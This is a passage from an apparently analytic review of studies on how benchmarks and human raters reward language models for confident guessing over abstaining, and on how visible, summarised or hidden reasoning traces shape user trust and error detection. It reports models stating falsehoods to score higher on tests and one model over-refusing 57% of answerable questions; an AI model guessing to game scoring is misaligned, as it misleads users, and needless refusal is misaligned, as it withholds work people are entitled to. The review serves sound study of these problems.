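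A test could instead award 1 point for a correct answer, deduct $k$ points for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. A guess with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$, so guessing beats abstaining on average only when $p$ exceeds $k/(1+k)$. This is the rule given earlier for choosing between an uncertain answer and abstaining, with $k$ as the loss from a mistake. The next table compares the expected score with the gain in satisfaction.

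| Chance the guess is right | Gain in satisfaction | Score if $k = 1$ | Score if $k = 3$ | Score if $k = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.57 | −1 | −3 | −9 |
| 25% | +1.76 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 50% | +1.95 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 75% | +2.13 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | +2.25 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

When satisfaction ratings are rescaled so that an abstention scores 0 and a true answer scores 1, a false answer scores about 0.68. To reproduce that in the test, the penalty $k$ would have to be −0.68, which would reward wrong answers.

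The labelling experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues suggests how large $k$ can be when people act on the answers. Compared with no suggestion, a right one raised accuracy on ambiguous phrases by 7 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 27. The harm from a wrong suggestion was therefore nearly four times the benefit of a right one, so showing a suggestion was worthwhile only if it had at least about a 79% chance of being right. This threshold is uncertain because the 7-point benefit was not statistically significant, and it would be higher if the true benefit were smaller.

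### Benchmarks that also reward guessing

Automated tests create a similar incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In the notation above, $k = 0$, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one.

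Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when it is unsure and one that always guesses. If both can answer 60 of 100 questions, and the guessing model gets 10 of the other 40 right, it scores 70 to the abstaining model's 60, despite making 30 false statements. With a penalty of $k = 1$ for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 40 and the abstaining model would still score 60.

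*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

The team proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worth the risk. They tested this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the method beat the unmodified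 model at every penalty. With no penalty, that version chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

Models still don't respond to penalties as well as they should. In the same experiment, the models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but with $k = 3$ or $k = 9$ all four unmodified models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports an even weaker response in 11 models on tests of mathematics, medicine and science. These models typically abstained on under 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even with penalties as high as 100 points.

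Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they applied the penalty during training. They trained a small model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting a penalty for each error. Without a penalty, the model got around 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties between 1 and 5, it got under 2% wrong and abstained mostly on the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. They found the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on medical questions.

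Benchmarks give a falsehood stated with certainty the same score as an abstention, but participants in Nahar and colleagues' study scored the falsehood much higher. Changing the benchmarks would therefore help, but it would not remove the raters' influence.

### How far the raters were wrong

OpenAI ranks a wrong answer below no answer, but these participants ranked it above. They seem to have doubted the false answers without rejecting them, since they gave them an average accuracy rating of about 3.1, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Their preference would clearly be a bias if they had recognised the answers as false.

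If we read the accuracy scale as a probability, with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%, a rating of 3.1 means about a 52% chance of being right. This conversion is crude, because someone might choose 3 for an answer they consider partly true. But 52% is just above the 50% threshold for low-stakes questions such as trivia. Preferring these answers to abstentions could therefore be sensible for such questions, though not where mistakes have serious consequences.

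The average may also combine ratings from participants who believed a falsehood with ratings from others who saw through it. Nahar and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare satisfaction scores for abstentions with those for falsehoods that participants rated "Not at all accurate". If those falsehoods still score higher, the bias is real, but if they score about the same, raters are mostly rewarding answers that might be true.

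The choice of questions also makes the abstentions look bad. Every question had a published answer, and many are easy to look up. A rating of 1 is reasonable for a chatbot that can't say what happens if you swallow gum. An abstention would be more impressive on a question the model has no way to answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time. A rater who knew how obscure that date was might well prefer "I don't know".

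Raters are also right to object to too much caution. In a test cited by Nahar and colleagues, a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but it declined 57% of the answerable questions.

A wrong answer had no consequences for the participants, since they did not act on it and their pay did not depend on whether it was true. In real life, a wrong answer to some of the questions could hurt someone, such as how to sober up quickly or how to stop someone choking during a seizure. Nahar and colleagues do not report satisfaction separately for these questions, so their results do not show whether participants were more cautious about them. They say future work should test higher-stakes settings, where declining to answer may have different consequences.

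Participants apparently value caution in principle. They averaged 4.12 out of 5 when asked whether it is more ethical for an AI to decline than to risk giving false information. The paper describes this item as reverse-coded, but the figure makes sense only as agreement with the statement. Participants were neutral (3.03) on whether they would rather get some answer than none. People who hold these views and still give an abstention the lowest score may be answering the question literally, since they can approve of the model's decision not to guess but be completely unsatisfied with what they got.

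It is harder to say which way the artificial falsehoods affected the result. The researchers asked for believable errors, which may have satisfied raters more than typical hallucinations would. But most people know something about gum and brown sugar, while real hallucinations often concern obscure details that users can't check, so they may arouse less suspicion and score even higher.

None of the abstentions suggested where to look, asked for more detail or offered the part of the answer that the model could give correctly. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that a medical system could recommend further tests when the evidence for a diagnosis is inconclusive. A reply like that might satisfy people much more than "I'm unable to answer that question", while still avoiding a guess.

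Nahar and colleagues use an example to show how training on ratings could teach models to guess. A user asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and sees two replies, "State College", which is false, and "I'm not confident enough to answer". They suggest that the user may prefer the first even while suspecting it is wrong. The concern is reasonable, but their experiment did not test this choice, because participants rated one response at a time. Seeing one model admit uncertainty might make a rater more suspicious of the other's confident answer, which would narrow the gap in ratings between the two replies.

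## Trust in answers shown with and without their reasoning

Users who get an answer without its reasoning still have the answer, so we should expect them to react more mildly than users who get a refusal or an abstention. Researchers have mostly looked for this reaction by measuring trust, for example by how often people follow a model's advice.

### Three kinds of missing reasoning

A rater may see an answer without reasoning because the model wrote none, because it wrote some that the rater doesn't know about, or because the rater knows the reasoning exists but cannot see it. Studies tend to call all three cases "no reasoning" or "no explanation", although people may react to them differently.

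Suppose two models both reply that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but only one reasoned first. A rater who doesn't know which one did has no reason to trust either reply more. Hidden reasoning can then affect trust only indirectly, by improving the answer or by making the rater wait longer.

Knowing that a reasoning trace has been withheld can directly raise or lower a rater's trust in the answer. The rater may trust it more because the model seems to have worked on it, or less because the company might have something to hide.

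Recent experiments differ in which of these situations they create. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot built on GPT-4o that advised people on personal problems. GPT-4o does not write a trace before it answers, so nothing was withheld from the group that saw no "thinking". In Palod and colleagues' experiment, there was a trace, but the comparison group did not see it and had no sign that it existed. Participants who saw Chen and colleagues' "AI is thinking" spinner knew about the reasoning, but nobody told them that the researchers had chosen to withhold it.

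### What the providers show

OpenAI keeps the raw traces of its hosted models from developers and ordinary users. The traces of its gpt-oss models are available because anyone can download and run those models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can include the raw trace in a reply, but adds that the company's hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being". OpenAI's current guide for developers still describes the reasoning as "internal", though developers can request a summary. Vercel, which gives developers access to models from many providers, documents this option, using GPT-6 Astra as its example.

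In November 2025, Chen and colleagues listed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 as products that reveal their reasoning, but noted that ChatGPT and Gemini abbreviate it. Palod and colleagues observed that Anthropic also seems to show only summaries. Someone who reads a summary may take it for the whole trace.

### A hiring experiment with hidden reasoning

Chen and colleagues recruited 752 people online and randomly assigned each of them to see no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. The participants acted as hiring managers and made decisions over 40 rounds, without learning between rounds whether they had been right. Candidates had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and the correct decision was set by a formula that gave personality fit the most weight.

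For the first 20 rounds, participants saw only education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the last 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. Participants and the AI learned from the same ten past hiring decisions. Chen and colleagues chose the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first 20 rounds and less accurate in the last 20.

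Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the recommendations. The extensive text gave three reasons for each one, and the brief text gave only the first. Both appeared word by word, as in commercial chatbots. The spinner lasted as long as the brief text took to appear, so waiting time can't explain a difference between the spinner and brief-text groups.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI: same information | Agreement with the AI: participant has extra information | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
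|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

In the first phase, the increase in agreement was significant for extensive reasoning (p = 0.005) but fell just short of significance for brief reasoning (p = 0.053). In the second phase, both increases were significant (p < 0.001).

The length of the reasoning made no significant difference in either phase. This surprised Chen and colleagues, because earlier research had generally found that more elaborate arguments are more persuasive. But even the extensive version was short, at about 180 words in their published example, compared with about 60 for the brief one. A raw trace can run to thousands of words, and the experiment didn't test how people react to a text of that length.

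### The size of the effect

Hiding the reasoning lowered agreement with the AI by at most 2 percentage points in the first phase and 4.4 in the second. Over 20 decisions, that is less than half a decision in the first phase and less than one in the second. The effect looks larger in the second phase partly because there was more disagreement to begin with. Extensive reasoning eliminated a similar share of disagreements in both phases, about 18% in the first and 19% in the second.

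Lower agreement also doesn't mean that people thought less of the recommendations. A participant could reject the AI's advice because of a candidate's poor personality score and still consider the advice sensible, given what the AI knew. Higher agreement doesn't mean that people checked the reasoning and approved of it, either. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a study of 800 people, found that users often equate trust with agreeing with the outcome, even when the reasoning is flawed.

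### What happened to accuracy

The extra information made every group more accurate, but it helped people less when they saw reasoning. Both differences from the group without reasoning were significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning makes people trust the AI too much and neglect what only they know.

The gains exaggerate the cost of showing the reasoning, however. Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when people did well to follow the AI. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started from a higher level. If $d$ is the first-phase advantage of the extensive group over the group without reasoning, the difference between them in the second phase is

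$$d + 15.0 - 18.2 = d - 3.2$$

Each decision was a yes or a no, so a participant who switched to the AI's recommendation either corrected a mistake or made one. If reasoning only moved people towards the AI, a 2-point increase in agreement could raise accuracy by at most 2 points, so $d$ is between 0 and 2. In that case, people who saw extensive reasoning in the second phase were between 1.2 and 3.2 points less accurate than people who saw none. Their agreement with the AI was 4.4 points higher, and by the same arithmetic, between 2.8 and 3.8 of those points came from agreeing with wrong recommendations.

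Hiding the reasoning made people's decisions slightly worse when the AI was the better judge and slightly better when the people were. The lower trust in the second phase should not count as a bias against withheld reasoning, because it was a fair response to a recommendation that did not account for the most important score.

Participants also read a rewritten version of Gemini's reasoning instead of the raw trace. Chen and colleagues told a language model to rewrite it and give three reasons "that support the final decision". For the brief version, they also told the model to state a clear decision and avoid wording such as "difficult to decide". They had suggested that reasoning might help people judge an AI because it contains signs of inconsistency and doubt, but the rewriting probably removed many of those signs. A raw trace in which the model reverses its decision twice could well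 lower trust. The results apply better to the tidy summaries in commercial products, which the researchers set out to imitate, than to raw traces.

### Trust and perceived competence

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Cox and colleagues asked people what they thought of the system. Their results cover 234 people in the United States. Each person told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them, and the chatbot replied to each with a short suggestion. Two of the three groups first saw, for five seconds, a panel of "thinking" about either expert guidance or emotional support.

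GPT-4o wrote the thinking as one or two sentences about the chatbot's values and intentions, such as an aim to rely on evidence-based strategies. These sentences were unrelated to how the chatbot reached its advice, and the instructions for writing that advice were the same in all three groups.

| Rating | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
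| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Desire to use the chatbot again (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

Thinking about expertise raised understanding and trust by 10 points compared with no thinking (p = 0.033). The groups did not differ significantly in how competent they found the chatbot or how much they wanted to use it again, although the study could have missed small differences.

Only one of the four questions behind the 10 points asked about trust. The other three asked whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs or intentions. The thinking often restated the user's problem, which is an easy way to seem understanding. Some participants also took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully, though the wait irritated one participant. The group without thinking saw no thinking panel, so the study can't separate the effect of the words from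 that of the pause.

Hiding the thinking made the chatbot seem less understanding or trustworthy, but not clearly less capable. The displayed thinking played no part in producing the advice, so reading it gave people no good reason to trust the advice more. They seem to have overrated the chatbot when its thinking was visible, rather than fairly marked it down when the thinking was hidden.

### Ratings and rankings of explained answers

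Before long reasoning traces became common, researchers studied the short explanations that models can add to their answers. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters who needed a headline. For each of two article snippets, participants saw 11 suggestions one at a time. They rated whether each made sense, whether it helped them decide and whether they trusted the assistant. They then ranked several suggestions by trustworthiness.

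Participants' separate ratings did not differ significantly between types of reply. They mostly agreed that they trusted the assistant, with or without an explanation. When ranking the replies, however, they clearly preferred headlines with explanations. They ranked an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make up below a sincere one but above none.

However, the only unexplained headline in the rankings was introduced with the words "After thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities", which the researchers had added to see how people would react to a claim of reasoning without the reasoning. It may have lost because the introduction sounded like an empty boast, and some participants did say that references to long, deep thought made a reply less trustworthy. The researchers left the plain headline out of the rankings, so the rankings don't show whether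 it would have lost too.

Sharma and colleagues argue that the separate ratings are closer to everyday use, because people normally see one reply at a time. That is reasonable, but the ratings may have been too coarse to detect a modest preference. Each participant answered 66 rating questions, and the answers clustered near the top of a five-point scale, so participants may have given the same score to replies they liked to different degrees.

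### Explanations that expose weak answers

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, used side-by-side comparisons to test more informative explanations. The answers came from a retrieval-based system, which finds relevant documents and writes its answer from them. Participants saw two answers to the same question and chose which they trusted more. One drew on passages that covered the question well, while the other covered only part of the topic or had no documents behind it. Participants then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

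Without explanations, participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%). With explanations, the number rose to 165 (55%). In 69 comparisons, the participant switched from preferring the worse answer to preferring the better one.

This effect is much larger than in the hiring experiment, but the explanations contained no reasoning. They listed an answer's sources, linked each statement to a source, or indicated whether the answer had left out important aspects. They were always truthful, and some of the weaker answers came with a warning that they had "no traceable origin". That comes close to telling participants which answer to distrust. Even so, some participants ignored sources on matters of opinion.

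The results are also less reliable than 300 comparisons would suggest, because only 21 people made them and six of those people made 180. Participants judged each pair twice, with only the explanations changed, so they could easily have guessed that the new information was supposed to matter.

Even so, the study identifies a drawback to withholding information that would reveal which answer is better. A good answer shown without that information gets less trust than it deserves. The arguments hidden in the hiring experiment were less useful for telling good recommendations from wrong ones, because the AI gave equally confident reasons for both.

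### If raters knew that someone was hiding the reasoning

Searches of the literature found no experiment in which raters learned that a model's reasoning existed and that someone had chosen to withhold it. The spinner and the claim of deep thought come closest, but raters who saw them weren't told of any decision to hide something. The nearest evidence on deliberate withholding comes from research on people who keep information to themselves.

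*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge those who withhold personal information. In one, which Vedantam (2016) described on American public radio, participants chose between two possible dating partners. One declined to answer whether they had ever hidden a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, while the other was far more open. In another, participants acted as employers. According to Discover magazine, they would rather hire a candidate who admitted using drugs than one who didn't answer the question.

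John and colleagues found that people who withhold information seem less trustworthy, and that others judge them negatively when they choose to withhold it. The people who withheld information did not foresee this. If users react to companies the same way, a company that announces it is hiding a reasoning trace could lose more trust than one that shows an unflattering trace.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people were not suspicious enough of withheld information. In their game, a sender has private information and decides whether to reveal it to a receiver. In theory, a sender with anything good to reveal should reveal it. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely, and the receiver guesses the average quality of the products whose sellers stay silent. If every seller stays silent, the guess is 3,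 so sellers of 4s and 5s reveal their quality. The average among the rest falls to 2, so sellers of 3s reveal theirs too, and then sellers of 2s do the same. Only sellers of 1s stay silent, so a sensible receiver guesses 1 when a seller reveals nothing.

Senders in the experiment tended to reveal good information and hide bad information. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback.

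The two findings can both be true, since a buyer can think less of a silent seller and still overestimate the product. But they suggest different reactions to a hidden reasoning trace. John and colleagues' participants judged people who had dodged an embarrassing question, so they could easily notice the silence and take it as a sign of bad character. Receivers in an abstract game have less reason to read silence that way. The reaction may also depend on who is withholding. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* compares John and colleagues' study with another from Harvard Business School, and reports surprising differences in how withholding hurts individuals and businesses.

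If a company hides the reasoning traces for all its answers, unlike a sender who chooses what to hide each time, a missing trace is no evidence that a particular answer is bad. Users could fairly trust the company less because of this policy, especially if a competitor is more open, but the policy gives them no reason to trust one of its answers less than another. Users also rarely find out what a hidden trace contained, so they get little feedback that might teach them how suspicious to be.

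An experiment could test whether concealment lowers trust. Three groups would see the same answers after the same wait. The first would be told nothing about reasoning, the second would be told that the model had reasoned before answering, and the third would also be told that the company was hiding the reasoning. If the third group trusted the answers less than the second, the concealment would be the cause. Asking each group to rate both the company and the answers would show which of them they blamed.

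## Whether seeing the reasoning helps raters judge correctness

In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, people followed an AI's recommendations slightly less often when they could not see its reasoning. That caution is a mistake if the answers they stop trusting are correct.

### Two kinds of mistake

A rater judging whether an answer is correct can accept a wrong answer (false trust) or reject a right one (wrongful distrust). The counts below are invented to show how a reasoning trace could affect both errors. Each group judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

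| Invented example | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected (wrongful distrust) | Wrong answers accepted (false trust) | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 55% |
| Trace that informs | 75 | 25 | 35 | 65 | 70% |
| Trace that only persuades | 75 | 25 | 65 | 35 | 55% |

The persuasive trace gains nothing overall, because raters accept 15 more wrong answers as well as 15 more right ones.

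The false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can hide an increase in accepted wrong answers. It is 45% for the answer alone and 46% for the persuasive trace, because raters who see the trace accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. It is therefore better to look at the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

### Five ways of presenting an answer

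Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. These raters should know enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the explanation, so their judgement shows little about its effect.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

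- **Answer only** had no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace** added the full trace from DeepSeek R1, the open model that had answered the problems.
- **Summary** replaced the trace with a summary of under 250 words by GPT-4o-mini.
- **Argument for** added a case for the answer being correct.
- **Arguments for and against** added a case on each side.

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments from the question and answer alone, without seeing R1's trace.

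For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out or could not solve it. They then saw the AI's answer and judged whether it was correct. Those who had seen an explanation also reported whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

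| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

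The figures for correct judgements come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for some groups, but those in the appendix match the acceptance rates.

Nobody did well compared with guessing, which would be right half the time. Seeing the reasoning trace, rather than the answer alone, led to about 0.6 more correct judgements over eight problems, a gain worth about 15 cents.

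### Whether the trace helped

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. For the full trace, then, the figures do not show what the researchers conclude, that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The answer-only group also had the highest false trust rate. The researchers attribute that rate to participants' limited knowledge, but all five groups came from the same population.

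At face value, the result favours showing the reasoning trace. Hiding it led people to reject more correct answers and did not help them reject wrong ones. Their lower trust in the correct answers was mistaken but not unreasonable, because they had less information to judge by.

However, the groups were small. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 percentage points with the trace and 6 points without it. If we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between those gaps is about −4 to +34 points, so the trace may have helped a great deal or not at all.

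Participants' opinions of the explanations suggest how a trace could mislead them. Converting the published percentages back into counts gives this breakdown:

| Explanation | Did it help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Reasoning trace | No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Arguments for and against | Yes | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
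| Arguments for and against | No | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

When participants felt that a trace had helped them, they accepted nearly all answers, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they felt the trace had not helped. The pattern was the reverse for two-sided arguments. Participants said whether a trace had helped only after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. Even so, feeling that you understand how the AI reached its answer seems to be a poor sign that the answer is right.

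The trace helped most on problems participants could not solve. People who saw it judged 58.9% of these answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for people who saw only the answer. Those who saw two-sided arguments, which Palod and colleagues favour for such users, did slightly worse than the trace group, at 56.7%. When participants were sure they knew the answer, the answer-only group did best (80%, compared with 63.6% for the trace group), although few judgements fell into this category.

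### Arguments for and against

Participants who saw two-sided arguments or the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, and two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. The percentages imply 192 judgements each in the two-sided and answer-only groups, as if each group had 24 participants rather than 25. Both groups accepted 110 answers, but the two-sided group's 110 included seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones.

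This is an improvement in judgement rather than a general rise or fall in trust, but seven answers are not much evidence. Palod and colleagues found that the two-sided group was significantly more accurate than the answer-only group (p = 0.032) in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. Their simpler comparison of the same two groups gives a gain of 7.3 points (interval −2.6 to 17.0). They found no significant difference between two-sided arguments and the full trace.

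There is good reason to expect two-sided arguments to help. DeepSeek V3 was instructed to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so participants could not judge an answer by whether it had a supporting argument. A case against the answer gives readers something to compare that argument with. It may identify a mistake if the AI has made one, but may have to stay vague if the answer is right. In one published example, the answer to an integral was right, and the case against it listed possible errors, such as forgetting a factor of a half, without showing that the AI had made any of them. This might reassure an attentive reader, but the study did not test whether participants read the objections this way.

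The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. If $q$ is the share of its answers that are right, and people accept a share $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of correct judgements} = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

The trace and the two-sided arguments tie at about 60% because the researchers set $q$, the share of AI answers that are correct, at 0.5. With $q = 0.9$ and the same acceptance rates, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace, 66% with two-sided arguments and 59% with the answer alone. Accepting every answer would be correct 90% of the time, so doubting a reliable AI could make people much less accurate. In practice, they would probably learn to accept more of its answers. Two-sided arguments make more sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

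### How often people notice bad reasoning

Park and colleagues tested whether people notice errors that someone has deliberately put into the reasoning. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and description of a social situation, an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. Some of the reasoning was clean, and the rest contained one of three planted errors:

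- An **omission** removed a step that the conclusion needed.
- A **contradiction** made one step conflict with another.
- A **hallucination** added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Half of the verdicts matched the labels in a published set of moral scenarios, and half contradicted them. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on a scale from 1 to 7.

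| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants missed about three in five omissions, even though the researchers asked them directly about errors. The true detection rate was probably lower than this suggests, because some participants also reported errors in reasoning that had none.

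Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. The verdict's effect was clearest for clean reasoning, in which 4% of participants reported an error when the verdict matched the label and 27% did when it was the opposite. Trust in the clean reasoning fell from 4.45 to 1.97. Participants trusted contradictory reasoning with a matching verdict more (3.10) than clean reasoning with the opposite verdict.

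Judging reasoning by its conclusion is partly sensible, since an argument for a conclusion you are confident is wrong probably contains a mistake. Participants also paid some attention to the reasoning itself, because contradictions lowered their trust even when the verdict matched their own. But people who judge reasoning mainly by its conclusion will not learn much from it, and it is unlikely to correct their mistaken views.

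Park and colleagues also counted how often participants missed an error and then gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5% of trials with omissions, 14.5% with contradictions and 13.0% with hallucinations. Dividing these figures by the share of errors missed shows that, when participants missed an error, they gave such a rating 45% of the time for omissions, 47% for contradictions and 39% for hallucinations. Omissions therefore seem more dangerous mainly because people miss more of them.

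The exact percentages are doubtful. An appendix gives 42% for omissions with matching verdicts and 35% for omissions with opposite ones, but the overall rate, reported as 27.5%, has to fall between the two. Omissions come out worst in both sets of figures.

Participants also reported errors less often when the reasoning was worded confidently (40.5%) than when it was worded neutrally (47.0%), though trust was the same. These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so with confident wording participants may have raised fewer false alarms as well as missed more real errors.

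The study shows that people can read an explanation, miss its flaws and keep trusting the system. Every participant saw some reasoning, so we can't tell from this study whether flawed reasoning is worse than none.

### Why reasoning can persuade without informing

Checking a reasoning trace takes work because the reader has to follow each step, and a fluent wrong step can take as long to check as a right one. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants who read DeepSeek R1's raw traces reported more mental demand, effort and frustration than those who read summaries, explanations or traces known to be correct.

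The reward for checking the reasoning is often small. Suppose that careful checking would have raised a participant's chance of judging correctly in Palod and colleagues' study from 60% to 80%. With $0.25 at stake, it would have earned them an extra 5 cents on average, and few people would check an integration by parts for that. It is much easier to notice that the text sounds like an expert at work, and Palod and colleagues suggest that this is what persuades people. Effort may not be the whole explanation, because *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that automated judges also accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning.

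Omissions are especially hard to catch. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, or a hallucination by comparing a sentence with the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needs and notice that it is missing. Suppose a trace for the ibuprofen question reads: "Ibuprofen is sold without a prescription. Millions of people take it safely. It is therefore safe with your blood pressure tablets." Both premises are true, but the trace leaves out whether the two medicines interact.

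People leave out obvious steps in conversation, and listeners fill them in. Park and colleagues suggest that readers of a reasoning trace likewise assume that a missing step was too obvious to mention. Sometimes readers are right, so failing to notice an omission is not always serious. But omissions were the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models, according to the researchers' LLM judge.

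Summaries make this problem worse because they leave out steps by design. In Palod and colleagues' example, the full trace works through the integral, while the summary replaces that work with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". A reader cannot tell whether the model did the calculations properly. The summary group accepted fewer right answers than the trace group, perhaps because they had less to check.

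### When visible reasoning helps

The strongest results in favour of visible reasoning come from *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Fifty participants, recruited through university classes, checked GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. Some solutions contained a planted error, and participants had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. Each solution appeared in six formats, four of which are in the table.

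| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct solutions | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Plain reasoning did best on both measures of accuracy, but the comparison with direct answers is not quite fair because, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, a direct answer has few or no steps in which to locate an error. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could spot an error by comparing versions, which ordinary users can't do. The percentages are based on few judgements, since each person judged each format only once in this task and those judgements were split between correct and faulty solutions.

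The result is compatible with the less encouraging ones. Lim and colleagues planted wrong calculations and false premises, which are errors readers can find in the text, and many of their problems were simple enough for a student to check. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not check, and Park and colleagues found that people mostly missed omissions. Visible reasoning probably helps most when readers can verify the steps and the mistake is in one of them.

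Information other than the reasoning, such as sources, can help readers who can't verify the steps. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Similarly, Łajewska and Balog found that truthful information about sources helped people recognise the better of two answers.

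Making reasoning easier to read may not be enough to help people judge solutions correctly. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided traces into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depended on which. Eighty people checked solutions to four mathematical word problems, two of them wrong, using either these traces or ordinary ones. They rated the new format more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly with the new format and 68% with the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the new traces were about three times as long.

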